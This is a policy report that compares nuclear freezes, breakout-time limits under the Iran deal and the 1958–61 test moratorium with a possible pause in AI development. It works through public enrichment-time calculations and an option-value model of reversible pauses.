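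In November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker about 2,000 centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, in a building at the disabled fuel plant. His hosts said construction had started in April 2009, the month the inspectors left. Equipping the hall within 19 months would have been very hard without earlier practice elsewhere, and the IAEA believes a suspected enrichment site near Pyongyang is older than the Yongbyon hall. In *North Korea in 2011*, Hecker and Carlin (2011) write that the discovery left Washington and Seoul reluctant to negotiate again. Hecker and Carlin still favored new talks, to prevent another nuclear test.

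The freeze therefore worked well to delay plutonium production, but it was poor evidence that North Korea had given up the bomb, because inspectors could not rule out another program by confirming that a particular reactor was off.

### The frozen reactor and a paused AI developer

A paused AI developer resembles the frozen reactor much more than South Africa's dismantled arsenal because it keeps its equipment in working order. Yongbyon also provides evidence about long pauses, which the short pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic could not. After an eight-year freeze, North Korea needed only weeks to restart the plants it had maintained. A long pause does not by itself lengthen the restart time if the developer keeps its staff and maintains its equipment.

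A fully or partly trained model in storage resembles the spent rods, because a developer might produce a dangerous capability from it with a comparatively short reinforcement learning run. Rivals who watched only for a new pretraining run could make the same mistake as an outsider who watched only the reactor. Research on better algorithms could also continue out of sight, as uranium enrichment did, while the data centers covered by a pause stood idle.

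Other governments knew about the Yongbyon restart before it happened, whereas OpenAI's October 2026 restart became public 22 days afterward. Inspectors at Yongbyon reported the cut seals on the day they found them. This early warning did not stop North Korea, but it gave other governments several weeks to act before plutonium separation resumed.

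## The Iran nuclear deal's one-year breakout time

At Yongbyon, American negotiators wanted disablement steps that would take about a year to undo, but they had to guess how long each step would last. With Iran, they set a target breakout time of one year and then calculated which limits would produce it.

Iran agreed to those limits on July 14, 2015, in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. American officials estimated that Iran could then have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official under President Obama, later wrote that the one-year breakout time was meant to allow time for an international response, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). A State Department official told the same researchers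 that the figure had also helped in "selling it politically".

### The limits

Iran put more than 13,000 centrifuges in storage under IAEA monitoring, to use only as replacements. It kept 6,104 of its oldest model, the IR-1, and for ten years could enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them. For 15 years it could enrich to no more than 3.67% U-235, a level suited to power reactors, and could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas at that level. Iran had 10,000 kg before it cut its stock, according to a summary of the deal by Senator Manchin's office.

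The deal also blocked Iran from making plutonium for weapons. Iran had been building a reactor at Arak that could have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran agreed to remove the reactor's core, fill it with concrete and rebuild the reactor to a safer design. The IAEA certified that Iran had taken the required first steps, and the deal took effect on January 16, 2016.

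### Calculating the breakout time

An enrichment plant splits uranium into a small enriched stream, the product, and a large depleted one, the tails. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. They start from a value function, which assigns a number to each kilogram of uranium according to x, the fraction of it that is U-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture of U-235 and the heavier isotope U-238, and rises as the uranium becomes purer in either one. Separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the total value of what enters it:

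work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are their U-235 fractions.

Suppose Iran wanted 25 kg of 90% uranium, starting from natural uranium (0.711% U-235) and leaving 0.3% in the tails. It would need this much feed:

F = 25 × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 5,456 kg

The other 5,431 kg would become tails. The value function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so:

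work = 25 × 1.758 + 5,431 × 5.771 − 5,456 × 4.869 ≈ 4,800 units

If an IR-1 does 0.9 units of work a year, 5,060 of them do 4,554. At that rate, 4,800 units would take about 13 months.

An enriched stockpile shortens the breakout time because part of the enrichment is already done. The 300 kg of gas that Iran could keep contained about 203 kg of uranium, and each kilogram represented 4.66 units of enrichment work, or about 940 units in all. Starting with this stockpile reduces the breakout time to about ten months.

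The table applies the same formula to other cases. When enriched feed is plentiful, a plant can save work by leaving more U-235 in the tails, so the rows marked "plentiful" assume tails at the natural level. The last row assumes 20% tails.

| IR-1 centrifuges | Starting material | Work left (units) | Time for 25 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,060 | Natural uranium | 4,820 | 13 months |
| 5,060 | Natural uranium and 300 kg of 3.67% gas | 3,880 | 10 months |
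| 18,060 | Natural uranium and 300 kg of 3.67% gas | 3,880 | 3 months, once reinstalled |
| 5,060 | Plentiful 3.67% uranium | 1,310 | 3.5 months |
| 10,000 | Plentiful 3.67% uranium | 1,310 | Under 2 months |
| 5,060 | 60% uranium | 56 | 4 to 5 days |

The case with 10,000 centrifuges is close to Iran's position before the negotiations, and the resulting breakout time is slightly below the official estimate of two to three months. Most of the enrichment work happens in the early stages, when the centrifuges remove thousands of kilograms of U-238. Uranium enriched to 3.67% has already had about 64% of the work that weapons-grade uranium needs. The share is about 90% at 20% enrichment and 98% at 60% enrichment.

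### Why the official figure was 12 months

American officials included the permitted stockpile in their breakout estimate. As the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* points out, their statements imply that breakout with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium would take 12 months. The calculation above gives ten months.

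Most of the gap comes from the definition of a bomb's worth of uranium. The IAEA's benchmark is 25 kg of U-235, and uranium enriched to 90% has to weigh 27.8 kg to contain that much. The enrichment work left after using the stockpile then rises to about 4,400 units, which takes 11.6 months. A few weeks to rearrange the centrifuges for higher enrichment would bring the total to a year. The result also depends on the assumed output per machine, but outsiders knew the IR-1 well, and the United States had some of its own to test.

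The stored centrifuges cast more doubt on the official one-year figure. If Iran had reinstalled 1,000 of them a month while it enriched, its breakout time would have been about seven months. But it could not have done so unnoticed, because inspectors were monitoring the storage.

### What Iran could take back easily

Iran could undo some of the deal's measures on its own in weeks or months, but others would take years. The times in this table are rough estimates, except those for the stockpile, which come from the formula, on the assumption that all the uranium Iran gave up was gas enriched to 3.67%.

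| Measure | How to undo it | Time needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment capped at 3.67% | Feed enriched uranium back through rearranged centrifuges | Weeks | Iran reached 60% in April 2021 |
| Over 13,000 centrifuges in storage | Break the seals and reinstall them | Months | Iran mostly installed better models instead |
| About 9,700 kg of enriched uranium given up, most of it shipped to Russia | Enrich that much again | Over six years with 5,060 IR-1s, two with 18,060 | Iran had about 9,000 kg again by June 2025, some of it at 60% |
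| Arak core filled with concrete | Make and install a new core | Years | The reactor never ran, and Israel bombed it in June 2025 |

Even filling the reactor core with concrete may have been less permanent than it looked. In 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then Iran's nuclear chief, said on television that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes like the ones it had filled. He may have been boasting, and Iran did not use any such tubes to restore the old design. But an inspector cannot tell from watching workers fill a core with concrete whether there is a spare elsewhere.

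Relative to the amount of equipment Iran kept, shipping out its enriched uranium lengthened the breakout time the most. If Iran had kept a large stock of 3.67% enriched uranium, it would have had a breakout time of less than four months with the same 5,060 centrifuges, instead of about a year.

### Objections to the one-year figure

Critics pointed out that the year covered only the uranium and not a finished weapon. American intelligence agencies put the rest of the work at about another year in 2015, but according to the Congressional Research Service they assumed that Iran could do both jobs at once. The time to a first bomb is then the longer of the two:

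before the deal: max(2 to 3 months, 12 months) = 12 months

under the deal: max(12 months, 12 months) = 12 months

On these estimates, the deal barely delayed a first bomb, but it gave other governments more time to respond. Before the deal, Iran could have spent nine months making weapon parts in small, easily hidden workshops before starting the enrichment that inspectors would notice. Other governments would then have had two to three months to respond. Under the deal, Iran would have had to start enrichment a year before it had enough uranium for a bomb. Some steps, such as casting the metal core, can't start until the uranium is ready, so the deal probably also delayed the bomb by a few months.

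The calculation also assumes that Iran would use its declared plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* judged that Iran would probably use secret ones, because the IAEA would almost certainly detect a breakout at the known sites. A one-year estimate for Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, is little guide to breakout at a hidden plant. Defenders make a good argument that, while the inspections lasted, Iran would have had to hide a whole supply chain, because the deal gave the IAEA the right to timely inspections at undeclared sites and let it monitor the centrifuge program for 20 years.

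JINSA, an American security think tank, objected that Iran could still break out using the enrichment plant it kept. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* replies that negotiators aimed only to make a breakout harder and less attractive, not to rule it out. It adds that Iran was very unlikely to leave the NPT for a single untested bomb. Producing enough material for three bombs would have taken 5,060 centrifuges about three years, because the permitted stockpile would have sped up only the first.

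The limits were also temporary. Those on the number and type of centrifuges would begin to lapse after ten years, in January 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) examined Iran's unpublished plan for expanding enrichment and estimated that the breakout time would fall to four months by year 13, revising its earlier estimate of six months. Defenders of the deal pointed to the cap on the stockpile, which would last until year 15, and to rules meant to hold total capacity steady in years 11 to 13 even as Iran installed better centrifuges. They could also argue that without a deal the breakout time would have stayed at two to three months.

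Critics of the deal were right that the one-year breakout time would not last, though the deal collapsed long before its limits on centrifuges began to expire. President Trump gave the coming expiry of those limits as one of his reasons for leaving the deal.

### From a year to a week

Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and brought back sanctions. Iran kept to the deal's limits for another year. In May 2019 it began to breach them one at a time, telling the IAEA in advance, and said it would reverse the steps if it got sanctions relief.

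By June 2020 Iran was enriching uranium with more than 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges and several hundred newer ones, and it had 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to up to 4.5%. The Arms Control Association reported breakout estimates of three to six months. The formula gives about three months for the IR-1s alone if all that uranium had been enriched to 3.67%. By December the estimate was three to four months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021).

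Iran started enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021. In March 2022 a State Department official put the breakout time at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week".

Iran took almost three years from its first breach to reduce its breakout time from a year to a week. Inspectors reported the steps as they happened, and none was a dash for a bomb. The one-year breakout time was meant to give governments time to respond to such a dash, but Iran shortened it through small breaches instead. Any government that wanted to respond had to decide how many of these to tolerate. Once the breakout time was down to a week, even near-daily inspections would have left only days to act.

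State Department officials said that returning to the limits would no longer have restored the full one-year breakout time. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* says Iran could dilute or export its uranium and remove its centrifuges, but would keep what it had learned from running advanced machines and making 60% uranium. Better algorithms would have a similar effect after an AI pause.

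### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's "snapback" clause, which no country could veto, and UN sanctions returned a month later. A second American and Israeli campaign began on February 28, 2026, and a truce in April largely stopped the fighting.

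Before the June 2025 strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could enrich the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, and the 2026 war did not change that, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. The strikes therefore added about six months. These figures cover a complete weapon, so they are not comparable with the one-year breakout time. They imply that analysts now think building the weapon itself would take less than the year they allowed in 2015 and 2022.

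Bombing could not reliably remove Iran's enriched uranium. When the war began, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA believes about half was in tunnels at Isfahan. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, thinks Iran still has all of its nuclear material, probably at depths American bombs can't reach, according to Adevărul's *Iranul ar avea nevoie de un an pentru a construi o armă*.

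This stock makes a small secret plant much more dangerous. With uranium already enriched to 60%, 750 IR-1 centrifuges could produce enough material for a bomb in about a month, compared with seven years if they started from natural uranium. Newer models could do the same with far fewer machines. Iran's foreign minister says the containers are under rubble. If so, Iran would still have to dig them out, and satellites might detect the digging.

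Most of the people and knowledge also survived the bombing. David Albright, a former UN inspector, argues that know-how can be destroyed, since killing specialists could make it harder for Iran to build a working weapon. But Ephraim Asculai, who spent more than four decades at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, told Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan* that Iran had all the staff and knowledge it needed and most, if not all, of the equipment. He doubted that the damage would delay the program by more than two or three further years. That is longer than the American estimate, but he was discussing the whole program, while the American agencies were estimating the time to one bomb.

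### Iran's position in December 2026

Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025. In a November report, quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), the IAEA wrote that it could not verify the location or condition of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, or of 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. It could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of this uranium.

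The IAEA has also never seen a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats think the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains uranium, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

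As of spring 2026, American intelligence held that Iran had not resumed enrichment, and neither the United States nor the IAEA had described any evidence of a secret plant. The IAEA's board nevertheless voted in September to report Iran to the UN Security Council, and Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board's November meeting, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). On November 29, Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks.

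Iran now also refuses to ship its enriched uranium abroad, a step that did much to lengthen its breakout time in 2015. Its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said in November that not a single particle of enriched uranium would leave the country, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month*. Nobody outside Iran can confidently repeat the breakout calculation, because it depends on the number of working centrifuges and the size of the usable stockpile, and inspectors can no longer check either.

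## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

From late 1958 to August 1961 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped exploding nuclear weapons but kept their laboratories, weapon designers and arsenals. None of them let inspectors in. The moratorium is the closest precedent in weapons history for a pause in AI research, because the three governments gave up a kind of experiment rather than a weapon. Designers explode a bomb to find out whether a new design works, and AI researchers train a model for a similar reason.

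### Three years without a treaty

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of test ban talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. The talks opened in Geneva on October 31, but the Soviet Union kept testing until November 3. Eisenhower (1958) complained about these tests on November 7 in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, but he kept to the suspension.

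The commitments then became looser. In 1959 the United States and Britain extended their pause to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union said it would not resume testing until another country did, according to Time. On December 29, *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959) declared the United States "free to resume" but promised to announce any resumption in advance. Weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. People had begun to ask how soon the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, could test again, so by the next day Bankhardt (1959) was drafting a statement for the commission on its readiness.

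According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev answered on January 3, 1960, by pledging not to test unless the Western nations did. The moratorium rested on these two statements for the next 20 months. France, a Western nation that had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961.

### The Soviet series of September 1961

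On August 31, 1961, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing, and it exploded the first bomb the next day. The most detailed history of what followed is William Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). Ogle led the test division at Los Alamos, and four colleagues finished the book after his death. According to its foreword, the Soviet Union conducted 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton (the force of a million tons of TNT). The largest was 63 megatons according to the foreword and 58 according to President Kennedy, but the usual estimate today is about 50.

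Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of breaking the moratorium. The Soviets had given other governments almost no warning, but it is less clear that they broke a promise. Eisenhower had let the formal US commitment expire, and Khrushchev could say that the French tests had released him from his own. According to the National Security Archive (2003), a research group that publishes declassified documents, advocates of small battlefield weapons had pressed both Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the moratorium so that the laboratories could test these weapons.

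The Soviet Union gained its head start by preparing in secret. Kennedy said the work had gone on for many months while American and British diplomats were negotiating in Geneva. In his *Memoirs*, the Soviet bomb designer Andrei Sakharov recalls Khrushchev telling the scientists on July 10 that tests would resume that autumn, so the Soviet restart took at least 53 days, and other governments knew of it only on the last day. The United States began its own preparations after the first Soviet explosion and did not explode a bomb in the atmosphere until more than five months after the Soviet series had ended.

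In an address on March 2, 1962, released by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy described what the Soviet Union had gained from its latest test series. Before the moratorium, the United States had carried out 20 tests of around a megaton or more. The Soviet total of such tests rose from 16 to 30 in the autumn of 1961 alone. Kennedy said that the series had not given the Soviet Union superiority, but that it had given Soviet laboratories data to work on for two or three years before another series. He feared what they might have after that second series if the United States stood still.

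On this account, the Soviet restart time was weeks or months, but the breakout time was several years. The United States therefore lost information and prestige when it was surprised, but still had enough time to respond. If a single test series had been enough to produce a decisive weapon, the eight months the United States needed to resume atmospheric testing would have been far too long.

### Ten days underground, six months in the open air

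Kennedy authorized underground tests on September 5, and the first took place in Nevada on September 15. In their epilogue, Ogle's editors attribute this speed mostly to luck. Many test specialists had left or moved to other work when the moratorium began, but the laboratories later regrouped their test teams. The Livermore laboratory in California had also collected equipment for Plowshare, a project to use nuclear explosions for civilian jobs such as digging canals. The people and some of the equipment were therefore available, although nobody had kept them there to resume weapons testing. But most of the construction crews had gone, and engineers continued to struggle with underground testing methods for some time.

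Atmospheric tests took much longer to resume. The United States had dismantled most of the complex installations it needed for them, both in Nevada and in the Pacific. Kennedy took 62 days after the first Soviet test to announce, on November 2, that he had ordered preparations, partly because many scientists and members of his own administration thought atmospheric tests unnecessary and likely to cause resentment abroad, according to Time's *The Atom*. An aircraft dropped the first bomb near Christmas Island, in the Pacific, on April 25, 1962, which was 174 days after the announcement and 236 days after the first Soviet test.

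High-altitude tests, which needed rockets, took even longer. In May 1962 an Air Force depot reported that it had "scraped the bottom of the barrel" to find four missiles. On the first launch with a live warhead, in early June, the radar lost track of the missile and Ogle recommended destroying it in flight. The first successful test came in July. Some of this trouble would have occurred even without a moratorium, because the United States had little experience with such tests in 1958.

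| Kind of test | Decision to prepare | First test | Restart time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, atmospheric | July 10, 1961, or earlier | September 1, 1961 | At least 53 days |
| American, underground | September 5, 1961 | September 15, 1961 | 10 days |
| American, atmospheric | November 2, 1961 | April 25, 1962 | 174 days |
| American, high altitude | About November 1961 | July 1962 | About eight months |

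The same country, with the same scientists, thus had very different restart times for different parts of one program.

### Kennedy's case against waiting in readiness

In the March 1962 address, Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. Some people had suggested trying one while keeping American test preparations up to date, so that the United States could respond quickly if the Soviets surprised it again. Kennedy answered that "we cannot keep top-flight scientists concentrating on the preparation of an experiment" that might never take place, and that large laboratories could not stay on standby waiting for another country to break its word. He said the government had looked into the idea and found it impossible.

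He thought the difficulty was greatest "in a society of free choice", where scientists can leave for more interesting work. A government that can order scientists to stay and can keep their preparations out of the newspapers would have an advantage in any uninspected pause.

The underground tests of September 1961 are evidence against the broad form of Kennedy's argument. American specialists were ready within ten days because they had spent the moratorium on related work that was worth doing anyway. His argument is stronger for atmospheric tests, for which no such work existed. AI researchers at a paused company are much more like the underground specialists, since they can stay in practice by improving existing products and running smaller experiments.

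Designers kept developing weapons during the moratorium, and the military put some into service without a full test. Robert Thorn, deputy director of Los Alamos, told a congressional panel in 1985 that later tests had revealed faults in several types, and that the laboratories had trusted their theories too much. Ogle's editors quote him in arguing against a permanent test ban. Thorn and the editors had spent their careers in weapons work and wanted tests to continue, so their judgment of how much the country needs them deserves some caution. The faults are still a warning that research can continue through a pause while researchers lose the means to find their mistakes.

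### The pause of June 1963

On June 10, 1963, Kennedy offered another uninspected pause, this time only on atmospheric tests. In a speech at American University in Washington, he said the United States would not conduct them as long as other states did not, and would not be the first to resume. The psychologist Charles Osgood had recommended this kind of small step, which the other side could reciprocate. Negotiators met in Moscow in July, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, eight weeks after the speech. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

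Negotiations also accompanied the 1958 pause, but they had to start almost from nothing. By March 1962 the negotiators had met 353 times. In April 1959 Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev about ways to end testing (Eisenhower, 1959, *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*). In February 1960 he proposed ending tests in every environment that the parties could effectively monitor (Eisenhower, 1960, *The President's News Conference*). The 1963 treaty follows much the same plan, so the negotiators in Moscow could draw on work already three years old.

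The narrower pause was also easier to check. A government can detect an atmospheric test from outside the country, for example by collecting radioactive debris, but an underground test looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. In his *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection* of March 29, 1962, Kennedy insisted on a limited number of visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1963 the Soviet Union would accept at most three visits a year, while the United States wanted seven. The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

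Neither explanation accounts for the timing. Atmospheric tests were just as easy to detect in 1960, when the Soviet Union turned down a similar bargain. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then brought both countries close to nuclear war and gave both leaders a strong reason to want an agreement. The Soviet Union was also falling out with China. And both sides had just completed large series of atmospheric tests, the United States in November 1962 and the Soviet Union in December, so each had plenty of new data to study and less to lose by stopping. One case isn't enough evidence to separate these causes, but an AI developer might likewise find it easier to offer a pause just after finishing a large training run than just before starting one.

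The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty restricted less than the moratorium had. Its parties could keep developing weapons through underground tests, and the National Security Archive argues that the treaty contributed to the arms race by making such tests routine. If the parties agreed quickly only because they could still test underground, the 1963 pause is a poor model for stopping the development of a technology altogether.

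The treaty did little to prevent secret preparation, which had been the American complaint in 1961. It requires three months' notice of withdrawal, much longer than the one day's warning the United States had in 1961. But the United States had needed nearly six months to prepare its atmospheric tests, so it would have been about three months behind even if the other side had given proper notice.

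### Paying to stay ready

American military leaders wanted to close that gap. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the treaty conditional on four safeguards. The third, Safeguard C, was a promise to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly. This committed the government to something very like the standby that Kennedy had called impossible the year before. The Air Force modified aircraft to drop bombs, measure explosions and collect debris, and a special wing in New Mexico rehearsed test missions with laboratory staff.

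The readiness program lasted 12 years. According to Ogle's editors, two of whom had worked on it, support faded as a return to atmospheric testing seemed less likely. Even its backers in Congress had more pressing things to pay for. In 1975 the Air Force withdrew and President Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the safeguard. Ten years later, the test islands had mostly passed to other agencies, the equipment was obsolete or neglected, and few people with the right experience remained.

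A paused AI developer would have less need of a budget for maintaining readiness, because it could use its chips to serve customers in the meantime and cover their upkeep with the revenue. Its readiness would probably not decay as American test readiness did unless the pause also covered those commercial uses.

The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, when Congress imposed a temporary halt. Every president since has continued the halt voluntarily, although the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) gives the official restart time for an underground test as 24 to 36 months from a presidential decision. A 2022 directive allows 36 months for a test of an existing weapon with limited instruments. In 2003 Congress asked the government to be ready to test within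 18 months, but there has been no separate budget for test readiness since fiscal year 2010.

The official restart time is now roughly 70 to 110 times the ten days that the first underground test took in 1961. The laboratories never closed, and they stay in practice through subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They have conducted 34 since 1992. A 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences found that complying with environmental, health and safety rules would take longer than restoring the equipment. Of the five parts of a program, permission is therefore the slowest to restore, though a president could speed it up by declaring a national emergency and waiving the rules.

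The official estimate may therefore overstate how long a president in a hurry would need. In 2020 a Defense Department official said that the country could carry out a test with few instruments within months. But Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 22*, a trade newsletter, notes that no central program keeps the people and equipment ready even for the three-year deadline. The two figures also describe different kinds of test. An explosion alone would be enough to send a political message, but designers need instruments to learn from a test.

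### Trump's call to resume testing

At the end of October 2025, President Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear, and some people expected nuclear explosions while others thought he was talking about missiles. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear warheads. On November 5, President Putin told his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian test preparations. The American statement had changed nothing in Nevada by then, but it had given Russia a reason to consider preparing.

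Specialists quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to respond to an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. The United States has carried out 1,054 tests, far more than China, and has better simulations, so a halt by all countries preserves its lead. In August 2024 the head of the agency that maintains the American arsenal said there were "no technical reasons" to test, a much more confident view than Thorn's in 1985.

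The administration bases its case on the claim that other countries are already cheating. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said in February 2026 that China had carried out a secret test on June 22, 2020. The international organization that monitors the test ban said it had detected no explosion on that date. Very small tests are hard to detect, especially if a country muffles them in an underground cavity, so this is a smaller version of the disagreement that kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty.

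Officials have since ruled out some options but have not settled on a plan. Charter97's *NYT* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, says Trump told his aides to resume testing but nobody specified the kind of test. Sputnik's *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026), a Russian state media report, quotes an assistant secretary of state as saying in February that testing on an equal basis did not mean huge explosions in the atmosphere. In March DiNanno told a Senate committee that the government had not decided what form a test program might take, and he did not rule out underground explosions, according to Mediafax's *SUA evaluează reluarea testelor nucleare. Ce spune oficialul Departamentului de Stat*.

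On September 30, 2026, the United States set off a large underground explosion in Nevada using chemical explosives. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) described it as an experiment to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, engineers had placed the charge in a cavity about 300 meters down to imitate a muffled explosion. The article added in October that Washington had still not said clearly whether nuclear explosions would resume.

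If Trump's statement was a real decision, the official timeline for restarting tests would put the first one between late 2027 and late 2028. The lack of a test so far is therefore only weak evidence that he has dropped the idea.

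## Whether a reversible pause is cheaper to try

The United States risked little when Kennedy stopped atmospheric tests in June 1963, because it could go on testing underground. An AI developer that halts a training run but keeps its chips, model weights and staff is in a similar position. That is a reason to try a pause even when rivals probably won't reciprocate. The strength of that reason depends on what the developer learns from the pause and on whether a failed pause does damage of its own.

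### Option value

Option value is the value of being able to change course after learning more. Arrow and Fisher (1974) analyzed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for land that could be built on or preserved. Suppose the owner of a wetland can build now or wait a year, and building is irreversible. A building will be worth 60. The untouched wetland will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds, and the owner will learn which within the year.

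An owner who decides now, on averages, will build, because 60 is more than 50. An owner who waits will build in the bad case and preserve the wetland in the good one, for an average of 80. With E standing for the average over possible outcomes:

option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve]) = 80 − 60 = 20

The owner should therefore wait unless a year's delay costs more than 20. In 1994 the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave a similar account of firms that can postpone an irreversible investment, such as a factory. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) showed that the two option values are formally the same. He added that the right to postpone a choice and the information gained by waiting each have value only when the decision maker has both.

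An AI pause fits these models if the irreversible step is training a dangerous system. A company can resume training later, but it may be unable to recall a stolen system. It fits less well if a rival overtakes the company during the pause, because the company may never regain its lead.

### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to the choice between a pause that a party can undo and one that it can't. The figures here are invented. A party that pauses gains 30 if its rival reciprocates. If the rival does not, the pause costs 2 when the party can resume at once, and 40 when it has destroyed what it would need to resume. With p as the chance of reciprocation and c as the cost of an unanswered pause:

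value = 30p − c(1 − p)

break-even chance = c / (30 + c)

| Pause | Cost if unanswered | Break-even chance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 2 | About 6% | 4.4 at a 20% chance |
| Irreversible | 40 | About 57% | 2 at a 60% chance, 16 at 80% |

The reversible pause would always be the better choice if a rival were equally likely to answer either kind. But a rival may be more willing to answer a step that the other side cannot take back. If irreversibility raises the chance of an answer from 20% to 60%, the reversible pause is still better, by 4.4 to 2, but at 80% the irreversible one is much better. The two are equal at about 63%, so the choice depends on how much credibility irreversibility adds.

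Valuing both kinds of reciprocation at 30 in the example favors the reversible pause, because a rival who answers a freeze with a freeze can also resume within weeks. If a reciprocal freeze were worth only 10, the reversible pause would break even at about a 17% chance of reciprocation, and at a 20% chance it would be worth 0.4.

A party could also try the reversible pause first and take the irreversible step only if no rival responds. Suppose that the chance of a response is 20% for the pause and 60% for the irreversible step, and that every rival who would respond to the pause would also respond to the irreversible step. If the pause gets no response, the chance that the irreversible step will work falls to 50%, which is below break-even, so the party should stop. Trying the pause first is worth 4.4, while going straight to the irreversible step is worth 2.

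With chances of 20% and 80%, the irreversible step still has a 75% chance after silence, so the party should take it anyway. The trial then hasn't changed the party's decision, but it has lowered the plan's value from 16 to 14.4. This is Fisher's point about information, that a trial pause is worthwhile only if its result could change what the party does next.

### Osgood's small steps

Osgood, the psychologist whose advice Kennedy's 1963 offer resembled, wanted to reverse the arms race through small steps of this kind. In his 1962 plan, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction (GRIT), one side would publicly announce a modest concession, explain that it was part of a policy of reducing tension, and invite the other side to reciprocate in some form. It would take bigger risks only as the other side responded. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes his rules, one of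 which makes the plan more demanding than a single trial pause. The first side must keep up its initiatives "over a considerable time period" whatever the immediate response.

Osgood did not expect the side that moved first to let itself be exploited. According to Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear diplomacy, Osgood's expanded criteria of 1980 put much more weight on protecting that side if the other defected. *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) tested a version of the strategy that included some retaliation against opponents who took advantage of it, using a 30-round laboratory game.

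Kennedy's 1963 pause is the best-known example of the approach. Five days after his speech, Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, and within ten days negotiators had agreed on a hotline between the two governments. Neither side gave up anything that would have limited its later choices. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode, thought the exchange stalled that autumn partly because it had worked too well. Soviet leaders had begun to offer steps of their own, West Germany objected, and an American election was approaching.

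Kennedy may not have been following Osgood. The Belfer Center at Harvard says he knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said he himself had not heard of GRIT until much later, and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. The episode is therefore better evidence for single gestures that risk little than for Osgood's whole plan.

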